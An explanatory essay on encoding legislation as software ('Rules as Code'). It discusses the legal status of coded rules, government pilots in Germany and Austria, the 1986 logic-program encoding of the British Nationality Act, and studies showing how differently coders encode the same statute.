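In *Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020), a research group at La Trobe University in Melbourne comments on the draft. One member, the legal scholar Jeffrey Barnes, considers whether the code could be authoritative law, an official but non-binding document, or an administrative aid for the agency's own staff.

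To compare them, suppose nobody ran the March test and the legislature enacted the original clause about "weekly income". The code beside it still adds up the last 28 days of payments. On 15 March, the code returns a refusal for the woman whose salary works out at 381 a week.

**If the code is authoritative law**, the refusal is lawful until the legislature changes the code. This option is attractive because it offers certainty. A software company could copy the code without paying a lawyer to check it against the text, and nobody who followed it would learn years later that a court reads the statute differently. The legislature would also have to take responsibility for every choice in the code.

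Barnes cannot see how such a project would be feasible. In Australia, a law that stopped the courts from deciding such questions for themselves would breach the separation of powers. Even if a constitution allowed it, somebody would still have to decide what happens when the code conflicts with another section of the same Act, is applied to a situation nobody anticipated or contains a programming error. Most legislators would also be voting on something they could not read.

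This stems from a disagreement about what a statute is. Schmid's slides describe legal provisions as process models or decision models, and therefore "basically algorithms", which people now have to reconstruct from the text with some loss. If that description were complete, it would make sense to enact the algorithm itself. Barnes replies that no Act is complete on its own. Its meaning depends on other statutes and on the general law, and later events can raise doubts about it, as with the pregnant driver in Texas. Barnes's view seems more convincing, although Schmid's description fits a tax table well enough.

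The New Zealand Law Foundation report *Legislation as Code* (2021), by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, also examines whether code should have legal force. It treats an encoding as one interpretation of the law. On that view, enacting the code would give that interpretation the force of law and prevent the courts from adopting a better one.

**If the code is official but not binding**, the text prevails and the woman should win her appeal. The government still publishes one reference version, which agencies and companies can build into their own systems, and everybody can see how the government interprets the law.

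Barnes thinks a court would treat the coded version like the worked examples that drafters sometimes include in statutes, because both give an answer for stated facts. Australian drafters often use such examples, but at common law the rule prevails over an example that conflicts with it. If an agency wrote the code after the law passed, a court would ignore it as self-serving. Code that went through parliament with the bill might count for more, but only if ordinary members could follow the analysis, since otherwise a court could not attribute the answer to parliament. This is a practical reason to publish the decision tree as well as the code.

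The government would also have to decide who pays for mistakes. Louis de Koker, another contributor to the comments, describes a letter that the Australian Taxation Office sent in 2014 to a taxpayer named Pintarich. According to the letter, the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including estimated interest. Pintarich paid on time, and the office then claimed interest of about A$335,000. An official had typed some details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. A majority of the Federal Court held that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching that decision.

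An agency could try the same defence when its published code turns out to be wrong, although the case, as de Koker says, did not involve Rules as Code. De Koker therefore wants agencies to accept responsibility in advance for coding errors. A government could also promise not to penalise anyone who relied on its code in good faith. People would then get much of the certainty that authoritative code offers, and the courts would keep their power to say what the statute means.

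**If the code is an administrative aid**, the agency claims the least authority for it. Barnes finds some support for using code this way in routine work, where an agency handles many easy cases quickly, but thinks it would be misleading to call the code official. De Koker expects most coded rules to be used this way, in tools such as tax and benefit calculators. The agency can correct its code without going back to the legislature, and no constitutional problem arises. But if the agency doesn't share the code, every company still has to write its own version, and much of the benefit Mohun and Roberts hoped for is lost.

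An aid with no legal status can still settle most cases in practice. As Barnes points out, courts do only a small part of interpreting statutes, and most interpreters are officials and practising lawyers. The woman with the monthly salary gets the same refusal whatever status the code has. She can challenge it only if she realises something is wrong, which is less likely if the agency has never published its method.

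The official, non-binding version is probably best for most benefit and tax rules, provided the government says who is responsible for errors. Austria's proposals also keep the text binding.

### Where encoding should stop

Drafters can decide what to encode by subject. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes tax, financial regulation, data protection and rules for operating machines as suited to code, and constitutional interpretation as unsuited. It treats past court decisions as data to reason from and accepts that words like "reasonable" and "good faith" are deliberately hard to formalise.

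Data protection is an odd choice for that list, because the law students in Guitton and colleagues' study found many open terms in the GDPR. An encoder could still code some of it, such as the deadlines, but would have to decide clause by clause what to code.

Under the German plan, according to Hesse (2026) in *Gesetze als Programmcode*, software could decide cases that the law settles clearly, while people would continue to judge cases that involve discretion. Austria's resolution also reserves for people provisions that leave room for judgement. This approach works well for a phrase like "reasonable steps", but it depends on somebody noticing that a provision needs judgement. Few people would call the income test discretionary, yet the team still had to make a policy decision about monthly salaries.

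In the La Trobe comments, de Koker argues that an agency should not decide whether to automate a rule from its type alone. It should first carry out a public impact assessment covering the benefits, risks, costs and liability for errors. It should also lower its estimate of the savings, because coders can include only the exceptions they foresee, and people will have to spend time correcting the cases that fall outside them. If unusual cases are common, automation may cost more than expected.

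Barnes compares Rules as Code with the plain language movement, which also set out to make law accessible. That movement improved how drafters write, but it never removed the doubts that only legal expertise can resolve. If Rules as Code has similar results, governments will get clearer statutes and useful calculators but will still need lawyers.

### What governments are doing now

Some of the countries that started early have gone further than others. France has OpenFisca, an open-source platform that encodes tax and benefit law. News.at describes the efforts in Canada, Singapore and the Australian state of New South Wales as pilot and research projects. The two newest government plans come from Germany and Austria.

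Germany's digital ministers have approved a three-year trial, due to begin in early 2027, involving federal, state and local authorities. Hesse reports that it will include a shared digital workspace for modelling rules, a central office to coordinate the work and evaluate the results, and training for drafters and administrators. All the states can propose uses, and the results are supposed to be available across state borders.

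The trial will build on a project in Thuringia that has been testing since October 2025 whether rule-based logic and AI can speed up building permits. According to the ministry, the system has successfully checked several dozen applications. That is a small number, and a more useful figure would be how often its results differed from an experienced official's on the same application.

The federal digital ministry is also buying software for drafters. Its tender notice, *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, 2026), offers contracts to up to three suppliers over four years, worth at most €4 million in total. Suppliers may also provide training and "legal engineering". If legal engineering includes modelling the rules themselves, a contractor could choose between readings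 of a bill, and the ministry would need its own lawyers to check those choices.

The same ministry has launched a Centre for Legal Drafting to help officials write rules suitable for automation, as Behörden Spiegel (2026) reports. TUM Legal Tech's *Digital-Ready Tax Law (Digitaltaugliches Steuerrecht)* describes a study of existing Rules as Code initiatives, funded by the finance ministry. The study follows hackathons in which participants tried to formalise tax provisions. According to Schmid's slides, the digital ministry will also look at alternatives to Rulemapping, including AI agents.

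Austria is still at the stage of asking for a report. In May 2026 Süleyman Zorba, a Green member of parliament, proposed a full Law as Code strategy with open-source standards, legal protection against automated decisions, a timetable and a budget. The governing parties rejected this and wrote their own resolution, asking the government to report on which areas of law are suitable, suggest pilot projects and estimate their effects on workload, processing times and legal quality. The resolution has no deadline, according to News.at. It also reports that an earlier Austrian pilot to automate parts of an EU regulation, which ran from 2022 to 2024, is now listed as inactive on an OECD platform.

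The National Council, the lower house of parliament, adopted the resolution on 15 October and voted down Zorba's motion, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat beauftragt GeoSphere Austria mit Betrieb der nationalen Schadensdatenbank zu Naturereignissen* (2026). The opposition FPÖ (2026) voted for the resolution but complained that it creates no legal obligation and predicted it would be discarded when the parliamentary term ends. The party preferred Zorba's version because it was more concrete, with a binding text, open-source code and no automation of discretionary decisions.

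Austria may start automating decisions before that report appears. Three weeks earlier, the National Council had passed a bill that lays the legal basis for fully automated administrative decisions and for paying benefits to people who have not applied for them (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). Agencies that use those powers will need encodings of the relevant laws, even if parliament never sees the code.

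## Translating a statute into logic, with the British Nationality Act as the example

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a research group at Imperial College London turned most of a statute into logic and ran part of it on a microcomputer, more than thirty years before anyone used the phrase "Rules as Code". The group chose the British Nationality Act 1981, which determines who is a British citizen, partly because it was controversial and partly because it was new, so no court decisions had yet complicated it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in July and August 1983 without any expert legal help. The full translation has about 500 rules.

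The group used the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. To answer a question, the computer looks for a rule that would prove the answer, then tries to prove each of that rule's conditions in turn.

### Section 1(1) as rules

Under section 1(1), a person "born in the United Kingdom after commencement" is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is "settled in the United Kingdom". Commencement was 1 January 1983, and a birth on that day counts. In slightly tidied notation, the group's rules are:

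```
acquires_citizenship(X, D, section_1_1) if
    born_in_uk(X) and born_on(X, D) and
    on_or_after(D, commencement) and
    has_qualifying_parent(X, D)

has_qualifying_parent(X, D) if parent(P, X) and british_citizen(P, D)
has_qualifying_parent(X, D) if parent(P, X) and settled_in_uk(P, D)
```

Here `X` is the child, `P` a parent and `D` the date of birth. The statute's "or" has become two rules with the same conclusion, and proving either one is enough. Another rule covers people who acquired citizenship and still have it:

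```
british_citizen(X, Today) if
    alive(X, Today) and
    acquires_citizenship(X, D, Section) and
    on_or_after(Today, D) and
    not lost_citizenship_between(X, D, Today)
```

The group's first version concluded only that `X` is a British citizen. Then they reached section 1(3), which lets some children register if they are not already citizens under the first two subsections, so the rules also had to record the date and the subsection. The word "parent" was harder to encode. A parent is a father or a mother, but under section 50 a man was the "father" only of his legitimate children, and under section 47 a child could become legitimate when the parents married. A man could therefore become a child's father, in the Act's sense, years after the birth, so the group had to attach a date to "parent" and change every rule that used it.

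Sergot and colleagues run the rules on a boy called Peter. The user wants to know whether he is a British citizen on 16 January 1984, and the computer works backwards from that question:

1. Peter must have acquired citizenship somehow, so the program tries section 1(1). The user enters that he was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, which is after commencement.
2. He needs a qualifying parent. The user names William as his father, and the program now has to prove that William was a British citizen on 3 May 1983.
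3. William was born in 1952, so section 1(1) cannot help him. Section 11(1) can, because it gave citizenship to people who, just before commencement, were citizens of the UK and Colonies with a right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. The user answers yes to both questions.
4. The user confirms that Peter has never renounced his citizenship or been deprived of it. The program reports that he is a citizen under section 1(1).

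At any stage the user could type "why" to see the purpose of a question, or "how" at the end to see the rules behind the answer. Few benefit systems since have offered claimants as much explanation. But in step 3 the user had to state whether William had a right of abode under a different Act, which is itself a question of law. The group suggested getting the answer from an expert or from a second program that encoded the 1971 Act.

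### What "settled" depends on

If William had been a foreign national living in Britain, Peter's citizenship would have turned on whether his father was "settled". Section 50 defines the word, roughly, as being ordinarily resident with no immigration time limit on the stay. The definition moves the difficulty to "ordinarily resident". Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, notes that the Act has only a partial definition of that term, plus a provision that people do not count as ordinarily resident while they are in the country in breach of the immigration laws. He calls this an exception without any rules. An encoder might write:

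```
settled_in_uk(P, D) if
    ordinarily_resident(P, D) and
    not in_breach_of_immigration_law(P, D) and
    not time_limit_on_stay(P, D)
```

No further rule defines `ordinarily_resident`, so the program takes whatever the user enters. Suppose a woman with permission to stay in Britain indefinitely works in Dubai for nine months of each year and gives birth in Leeds. Her child's nationality may depend on whether an official enters yes or no for `ordinarily_resident`. The encoder could replace that judgment with a required number of days, but Parliament did not set one.

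The breach condition also has to apply in section 7, where being "ordinarily resident" can give a right to register as a citizen. Kowalski observes that in a long statute it is harder to find every rule that uses a term than every rule that defines it. If an encoder added the condition to `settled_in_uk` but forgot section 7, the program would count an unlawful stay as ordinary residence under section 7 but not when deciding whether someone is settled in the UK.

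### The abandoned newborn

Section 1(2) covers foundlings. If someone finds a newborn abandoned in the UK after commencement, the law presumes, "unless the contrary is shown", that the baby was born there after commencement to a qualifying parent. To encode that phrase, the group had to think carefully about negation.

Prolog uses negation as failure, so it treats `not Q` as true whenever every attempt to prove `Q` fails, even if nobody has shown that `Q` is false. The group's first draft of section 1(2) gave the baby citizenship if it was *not* the case that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. In ordinary logic the two negatives cancel, so someone would have to prove that a parent qualified, which nobody can do for a foundling.

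Reading both negatives as failure to prove goes wrong too:

1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program cannot prove that either of them qualified.
2. It therefore treats "not born to a qualifying parent" as true.
3. That is "the contrary" in section 1(2), so the presumption falls and the baby is not a citizen.

The group concluded that only the outer "not" should mean failure to prove, while the inner one should require actual evidence. Prolog had no way to express the inner kind, so they replaced it with positive statements that somebody could prove:

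```
acquires_citizenship(X, D, section_1_2) if
    found_as_abandoned_newborn_in_uk(X) and
    found_on(X, D) and on_or_after(D, commencement) and
    not born_outside_uk(X) and
    not born_before_commencement(X) and
    not both_parents_identified_and_unqualified(X)
```

The rule now makes a baby with unknown parents a citizen, as Parliament intended, but it still contains several decisions that are not in the Act. It makes the baby a citizen from the day of discovery, although the group had read section 1(1) as giving citizenship at birth. They chose the later date because nobody is likely to know the exact birthday, and called it a reasonable approximation. The rule has no age limit for a "newborn". It also has no standard of proof for "shown", since the program accepts any fact a user types in.

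Suppose the parents turn up five years later and neither qualified. The program works out each answer afresh from the facts it has, so the child would stop being a citizen, and arguably would never have been one. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this in the Act and thought the drafters had not anticipated it. When the group demonstrated the program in January 1984, Home Office officials who had worked on the Act said such a tool could help with drafting.

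### People without documents

Suppose a woman was born in Leeds in 1985 to a mother who was settled in Britain at the time. The mother has died and the family has no papers. The daughter is a citizen under section 1(1), because the section depends on her mother's status in 1985, not on what anyone can prove today. But the program cannot prove `settled_in_uk` for the mother, so it cannot prove that the daughter is a citizen.

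Strictly, that result means "not proved". But it counts as "not a citizen" when another rule includes the condition `not british_citizen(X)`, because under negation as failure anything unproved is taken to be false. If an agency used such a rule to decide who needs a visa, the daughter would need one.

The program has even less information about a foundling's parents, yet it makes the foundling a citizen. This is because the daughter's claim requires proof that a parent qualified, while the foundling's fails only on proof that neither did. When an encoder chooses whether a condition must be proved or disproved, they also assign the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is missing. Parliament assigned that burden expressly in section 1(2), but many provisions leave it to the general law of evidence, and an encoder can easily reassign it by typing `and not` where `and`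 belonged.

Sergot and colleagues knew that negation as failure rests on the closed world assumption, that anything not known to be true is false. They considered it safe where legislation lists every case in which something holds, but not where another law might lead to the same result. Kowalski makes the more general point that negation as failure adds an "only if" to every "if", whether or not the lawmaker meant one. The invented benefit clause raised the same doubt. Kowalski suggests that encoders should have to declare a definition complete before the program may answer "no" because it failed to prove "yes".

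Under section 37(4), nobody can hold British citizenship except under the Act, so the Act's list of rules for citizenship is complete. The facts about a particular person may still be missing. The Imperial program reduced this difficulty by prompting the user for missing facts, but a user who does not know whether someone's mother was settled may well type "no". A safer design would accept "unknown" and report which piece of evidence the answer depends on.

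### Exceptions and defaults

Statutes often give a general rule first and the exceptions later. Section 11(1), which made William a citizen, begins "Subject to subsection (2)", and subsection (2) then excludes certain people. The group gave the exclusion a name and added it to the general rule as a negative condition:

```
citizen_at_commencement(X) if
    citizen_of_uk_and_colonies(X) and right_of_abode(X) and
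    not excluded_by_11_2(X)
```

Negation as failure works well here. Unless someone can show that the exclusion applies, the general rule does.

Other exceptions are easier to get wrong. Section 40 allows the Secretary of State to deprive people of citizenship in certain situations, but not "unless he is satisfied" that their remaining citizens is not conducive to the public good. Read as a plain logical statement, this means that if the minister deprives someone, the minister is satisfied. Kowalski shows what happens if an encoder enters it as a rule in that form. Told that the minister has deprived a man of citizenship, the program concludes that the minister must have been satisfied about the public good. A limit on the minister's power has become automatic evidence that the minister respected it. The correct encoding makes satisfaction a condition of the power:

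`may_deprive(minister, X) if grounds_exist(X) and satisfied(minister, X)`

Folding exceptions into the general rule in this way gives a program that runs easily, but as Kowalski says, the separate statement is closer to how people naturally express the law. It is also easier to maintain, because the encoder doesn't have to reopen old rules whenever the legislature adds an exception. Defeasible rules keep the two apart. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion by default and gives way when a stronger rule points the other way:

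```
r1: normally citizen_at_commencement(X) if
        citizen_of_uk_and_colonies(X) and right_of_abode(X)
r2: normally not citizen_at_commencement(X) if excluded_by_11_2(X)
r2 beats r1
```

If only `r1` applies to someone, the answer is yes. If both apply, the last line settles the conflict. Catala handles exceptions in a similar way.

Ranking the rules requires legal judgement, as does encoding them. In section 11, the words "subject to" supply the ranking. Elsewhere, an encoder may have to rely on maxims, such as that a specific rule beats a general one and a later rule beats an earlier one. These maxims conflict when the later rule is the general one. The rule against vehicles in the park has no exception for ambulances in its text, so there is nothing to rank. An encoder who adds one is probably right to do so, but is also amending the rule.

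### "Good character" and other vague terms

The Act uses phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest way to handle them. Their program treats each vague condition as met and attaches it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". They mention a more ambitious option, which is to derive rules of thumb from past cases and use them to replace the vague terms with concrete ones, but they deliberately left it out.

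The qualified answer is a good solution, and better than much of what came later, because a reader can see what remains to be decided. But it depends on someone reading it, and a payment system requires a yes or a no. An agency that connected this program to one would have to decide how to handle answers with unresolved conditions.

The group treated discretion similarly. Under section 3(4), the Secretary of State may, in special circumstances, extend a twelve-month time limit to six years. The group wrote one rule for the normal limit and another that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to extend it. The program doesn't predict that decision.

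They also reported that vague concepts occur only at the lowest level of detail, while the upper levels rely on concrete matters such as dates and places of birth and where the parents are settled. That is true of the Act's structure, but a vague term at the bottom of a definition affects every rule above it. For example, "settled" is an upper-level concept, but its definition depends on the vague term "ordinarily resident".

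Some of the hardest passages contained no vague words. One provision covers a person who "would have" become a citizen had they not died. The group rewrote it as a separate set of rules for people who had died, which was tedious but possible. They said their main difficulty was working out what the drafter had intended.

### Leith's objection and the group's reply

Philip Leith, who had moved from computer science to the law school at Queen's University Belfast, attacked this whole line of work in a 1986 article, "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming". The dispute reached *The Guardian* the following spring, and Kowalski replied there in April 1987. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) looks back on the argument and restates his side. He objects to the rule for section 1(1) as well as to the handling of vague terms.

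Leith thinks the group assumed that legislation has a core meaning that a technician can find and write down. He partly blames Hart, whose picture of law as mostly settled was then standard in British law schools. The barristers whom Leith and John Morison interviewed described law differently. One who worked on licensing said that the courts had defined every word of the statute, and that clients would pay to fight over each tiny point. Leith pictures two people in court, each waving a printout from a program at the judge. He thinks a legal position emerges from a contest with another position, so a program that contains only one of them does not represent the law.

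Leith also complains that the "if" of formal logic is a poor match for the "if" of English. Kowalski's own worry about the unintended "only if" shows that this complaint has some merit. Leith is less fair when he accuses the group of treating counterfactuals as ordinary if-then statements, since the 1986 paper singles them out as a notoriously difficult problem.

In their defence, Sergot and colleagues had limited their claims. They wrote that they had not addressed the "much more difficult" problem of simulating legal reasoning and wanted only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. They compared their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory, which cannot be rigorously proved correct, only refined by trial and error. But Leith quotes an earlier, broader claim by Sergot, who wrote in 1982 that law expressed in logic could function as "a program which interprets the law".

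Leith's criticism is strongest against the group's passing remark that, where the Act was imprecise or ambiguous, they could usually identify the intended interpretation "with little difficulty". The translator was working without legal advice, and someone who sees only one reading of a sentence will find it easy to interpret. Guitton and colleagues' experiment with law students showed that one reader's confidence is weak evidence that others would agree.

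Kowalski and Sergot later accepted much of this. *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990) distinguishes simple systems, which contain a single fixed interpretation of a text, from more complex ones, which contain several interpretations that may conflict. They thought the simple kind could help with routine administration, but preferred the complex kind for dealing with vagueness, testing proposed laws and advising citizens.

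Bob Moles, a colleague of Leith's in Belfast, went further. Bench-Capon (1994) summarises his position as "Law is not rules". If so, any rule-based encoding misrepresents the law. This view is hard to reconcile with the many cases, including Peter's, that rules settle without dispute.

Later evidence has gone against Leith on whether legal expert systems are useful. He wrote in 2010 that supposedly working systems turn out to be unused and little different from a list of boxes to tick. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) studies 95 sets of rules from the Dutch government's environmental permit portal, which people and businesses use every day. About 90% of the rules test a single condition, so "boxes to tick" is a fair description, but many people evidently need a list of boxes that someone has worked out correctly. Leith's other point still holds, because the portal,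 like the nationality program, contains one reading of the law and doesn't show users the argument for any other.

### Programs that tried to represent open texture

Researchers in the 1980s also tried to build the doubt into the program. Bench-Capon and Visser note in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* that people usually divide such systems into rule-based, case-based and statistical ones. The best-known early attempts used rules, cases or both.

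Anne Gardner's program, described in *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning* (1987), was designed to distinguish easy legal questions from hard ones. It analysed law-exam problems about whether an exchange of telegrams had produced a contract. When a legal rule used a term that no further rule defined, the program looked for a tentative answer in its common-sense rules and then checked it against stored examples from past cases. If nothing contradicted the answer, it classified the question as easy. If the examples supported conflicting answers, or it found no answer, it classified the question as hard and followed both possibilities.

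Gardner's program was a real advance on programs that settle every question in the same way, and it resembles how a good official handles a doubtful file. Its weakness is that it treats a question as easy whenever nobody has stored a contrary example. Given a common-sense rule that anything that carries goods is a vehicle, such a program would class the first delivery robot as an easy case. Susskind, reviewing the book, pointed out that any program that solves legal problems assumes some theory of law. Gardner's program at least drew openly on the debate over hard cases.

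Trevor Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot, one of the authors of the nationality program, proposed writing rules that compete. For the park, an encoder might include both of these:

```
argument for vehicle(x) if used_to_transport(x, goods)
argument against vehicle(x) if too_small_for_a_passenger(x)
```

The delivery robot satisfies both, so the program would present an argument on each side and leave the user to choose. The proposal answers Leith's complaint about the missing opponent, at least for arguments that the encoder has thought of, but it lacked a way to tell which argument is stronger. In *Open Texture and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon recalls that the proposal raised the question of what makes an argument persuasive, and follows researchers' attempts to answer it over the next 25 years.

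HYPO, which Kevin Ashley built with Edwina Rissland, worked from past cases instead. It covered American trade secret law, where a company sues a rival for taking confidential information. Ashley described about thirty decided cases in terms of "dimensions", features that make one side's position stronger or weaker, such as how many outsiders the company had told or what security measures it had taken. Given a new dispute, HYPO found the past cases that shared the most relevant features with it. It cited one for the company, answered for the rival by pointing out differences or citing a case that went the other way, and then gave the company's rebuttal. It could also vary the facts to show what would strengthen or weaken each side.

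HYPO showed that a program could produce something like the exchange between opposing lawyers without first reducing "trade secret" to a definition, though it did not decide who should win. The interpretation now took place in choosing the dimensions, because a feature that Ashley had not included could not affect any argument.

All these programs share that limit. *Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* explains that full automation is unsound here because it would restrict the arguments to those defending interpretations the encoder anticipated. The system therefore has to be interactive, so that a user can add an interpretation the encoder missed.

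### Signs of a buried choice

Most encodings in use today follow the nationality program and contain a single reading. Someone who has to review one can look for the places where the encoder probably chose between readings without recording it:

- A condition has an ordinary legal phrase for a name but no definition, like `ordinarily_resident`. Find out who supplies the value and what instructions they have.
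- A question on the input screen can only be answered by interpreting a law, as with William's right of abode.
- A date, number or unit appears in the code but not in the statute. The foundling's date of citizenship is an example.
- A condition begins with "not". Run the program on someone whose record is blank at that point, then on someone whose record contains proof. If the results are the same, the encoder has treated missing evidence as evidence.
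- Every case that fails a test gets the same definite answer. In one of the Dutch models Graus describes, a wind turbine's owner must notify the authorities only if four conditions hold, and any departure from them makes the result false. That is right if the statute lists every case in which the duty arises and wrong if another provision can also create it.
- An exception appears in one rule but not in others that use the same term. Search the statute for "subject to", "unless" and "for the purposes of", and check where each one ended up.
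- Part of the statute has no counterpart in the code. The Imperial group left out about 23 pages and described what was in them, including some decisions at the minister's discretion. An encoding with no such list may have gaps that even its author has forgotten.
- The program never returns "unknown" or a qualified answer, although the statute contains words like "reasonable" or "good character".

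## How much encoders of the same law disagree

A reviewer who has only one encoding has to guess where its author chose between readings. Giving the same text to several people and comparing their encodings makes those places easier to find. The few researchers who have tried this ran small studies but found large differences.

### Three coders and the Australian Copyright Act

In *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (2021), Witt, Huggins and colleagues reported what they describe as the first experiment of its kind. A longer article by Witt and colleagues, *Encoding legislation* (2023), gives the full design and figures. Over two weeks in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968. They had already worked together on a larger encoding project, so one might have expected them to write similar code.

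The coders used Turnip, a language in which one first defines "atoms", short statements that can be true or false, and then joins them into if-then rules. In the first week, each coder worked alone on four sections that allow fair use of copyright works for purposes such as research or reporting the news. In the second week, they encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. They began with a two-hour meeting to draft a shared list of atoms, and then wrote their rules separately.

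To compare two coders, the researchers counted the atoms or rules they had in common and divided by the average number the two had written. They did this for the code as written, and again after tidying it. The averages for the three pairs were:

| | Working alone (week 1) | After agreeing on atoms (week 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
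| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

Tidying meant making capitals and tenses uniform, removing words like "the", and repairing rules that would not run. Without it, the numbers mostly reflect differences in spelling. In the first week, one coder wrote 60 atoms and another wrote 106, with about one atom in common.

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) gives different figures for this experiment, with first-phase agreement of about 50% on terms and 3% on rules when meaning was compared. Those numbers match the untidied results for the second week in the original tables, so Horner and colleagues seem to have swapped two sets of results. Calling this a comparison of meaning is also an overstatement, since the tidying dealt mainly with syntax.

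The meeting clearly made the atoms more alike, but it is less clear that it helped with the rules. *ICAIL 2021*, a blog post about the conference where Alice Witt presented the work, points out that the rise from 17% to 39% may only reflect the shared atoms. Two rules can match only if all their atoms match. If a rule has three atoms and each has a 40% chance of matching, all three will match about 6% of the time. If each has an 85% chance, all three will match about 61% of the time. On this rough arithmetic, a shared vocabulary could explain the whole improvement, and the coders were still joining the same atoms in different ways. The sections also changed between the weeks, and the second set may have been easier to agree on.

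*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) tested a stricter method on most of the same sections, with two groups of four law students in Dhaka. The students learned to build each atom from one of five sentence patterns, such as subject, predicate and object. While the research team monitored them, the two groups' rules were 87% alike, or 97% when rules with the same meaning but different forms also counted as matches. When the students then encoded other sections independently, the figures fell to 18% and 37.5%.

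The study presents these results as encouraging, but the same researchers trained and monitored both groups, so the 97% may partly reflect how well the students followed their teachers. The 37.5% is probably a better guide to what two trained teams would produce independently, although the students were beginners working in a second language.

### Which differences matter

Some of this disagreement is only stylistic. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two without changing how the program behaves. Even counting rules is difficult. Horner and colleagues found 52 rules in a reference encoding of an Australian telecommunications code, where an earlier team had reported 36.

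Other differences look like style but may not be. One section of the Copyright Act gives the owner of a literary work, "other than a computer program", control over certain commercial rentals. Simplified, one coder wrote:

`rental_right if literary_work and not computer_program`

Another used a general rule with an exception:

```
r1: normally rental_right if literary_work
r2: normally not rental_right if computer_program
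r2 beats r1
```

Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound and find the single rule more straightforward. The versions agree whenever the record shows whether the work is a computer program. In Turnip's logic, however, a rule applies only once someone has established all its conditions, including the negative ones. If the record doesn't show whether the work is a program, the single rule cannot apply and the owner gets no rental right, while the version with an exception grants the right by default. As in the nationality program, which party loses when evidence is missing depends on how the rule is written.

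Some of the differences were plainly legal. The Act lists five matters to which regard "shall be had" in deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. One of the three coders entered them as ordinary facts rather than obligations. For the phrase "research or study", one coder wrote a single atom and another wrote eight, with separate ones for research and for study. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so Witt and colleagues think the single atom risks departing from the law.

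The percentages count all these differences equally. *ICAIL 2021* makes this its main criticism, because the experiment cannot distinguish code that looks different from code that behaves differently. So a 39% match between rules doesn't mean that 61% of users would get conflicting advice. The true figure could be much lower, but nobody ran the programs on the same set of cases to check.

### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

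In an earlier experiment that did compare results, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti recorded a car's speed with a sensor and asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of the speed limit. They described it in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). According to Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, the programmers were computer science students and the limit was 55 miles per hour.

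The programs issued different numbers of tickets for the same drive, even though speeding looks like an ideal offence to automate. It is a strict liability offence, as the Oxford blog Practical Ethics explains, so the driver's reasons do not matter and a program should only have to compare the car's speed with the limit.

The programmers disagreed partly because they had to decide what counts as a single offence. In a passage quoted on Slashdot, the researchers explain that the sensor supplies a continuous flow of readings. A programmer can treat each reading over the limit as an offence or combine consecutive readings into one. Suppose a car travels at 58, slightly over the limit, for ten minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second. Three programs could all use the correct speed and limit and still issue different numbers of tickets. One that counts each reading issues 600, one that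 combines them issues one, and one that tolerates anything up to 5 over the limit, as many police officers would, issues none.

Speed limits worked for decades without a precise answer to this question because an officer who stops a speeding driver normally writes one ticket. Automating enforcement removes that limit on punishment, which may never have been in the statute.

Some programmers were told to follow the letter of the law and others its intent, so the variation in tickets partly reflects their different instructions. A manager who tells a team to "just code what the law says" has therefore already made an important interpretive choice.

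### Mistakes and competing readings

Two encodings can differ because the law allows both readings or because somebody made a mistake. It was hard to tell which had happened in the copyright and speeding experiments, since neither had an agreed right answer. Escher and colleagues were able to distinguish the two causes because they chose a bankruptcy provision that contains an undisputed part as well as the vague phrase "undue hardship".

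The provision lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. The excerpt covered debts from fraud, domestic support such as child maintenance, and student loans. Every court treats these as separate categories and assesses each debt individually. Someone who owes both child support and medical bills can therefore be released from the bills but not the child support.

Nine of the fifteen teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and each of the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The researchers tested every finished tool on imaginary debtors with different combinations of debts. Only two tools, one from a team with a law student and one from a team without, gave correct and complete advice on all three categories.

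Five of the six mixed teams got the undisputed part wrong, compared with eight of the nine others. Legal expertise did not prevent errors, though the groups are too small to show that it makes no difference. The law students did more legal research, a median of 31 minutes against 7 for the computer scientists. They then had to explain what they had learned to a partner who wrote all the code, and most teams used an outline or flowchart for this. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

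One law student told a partner that if the user answered yes to the first question, the section applied "and we're done". A tool built that way would never reach the user's second debt. In another team, two computer scientists noticed that their reading would let a fraudster escape every debt by taking out a student loan. One remarked that this didn't seem right, but they thought it was what the text said.

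On "undue hardship", where judges differ, the tools tended to be harsher than the law. The participants did not recognise the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were too confident in their tools. All were students with a few hours to finish, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies that have refined their tax software over many years. The students' conditions were closer to those of a legal hackathon or a small charity, which also produce tools that the public uses.

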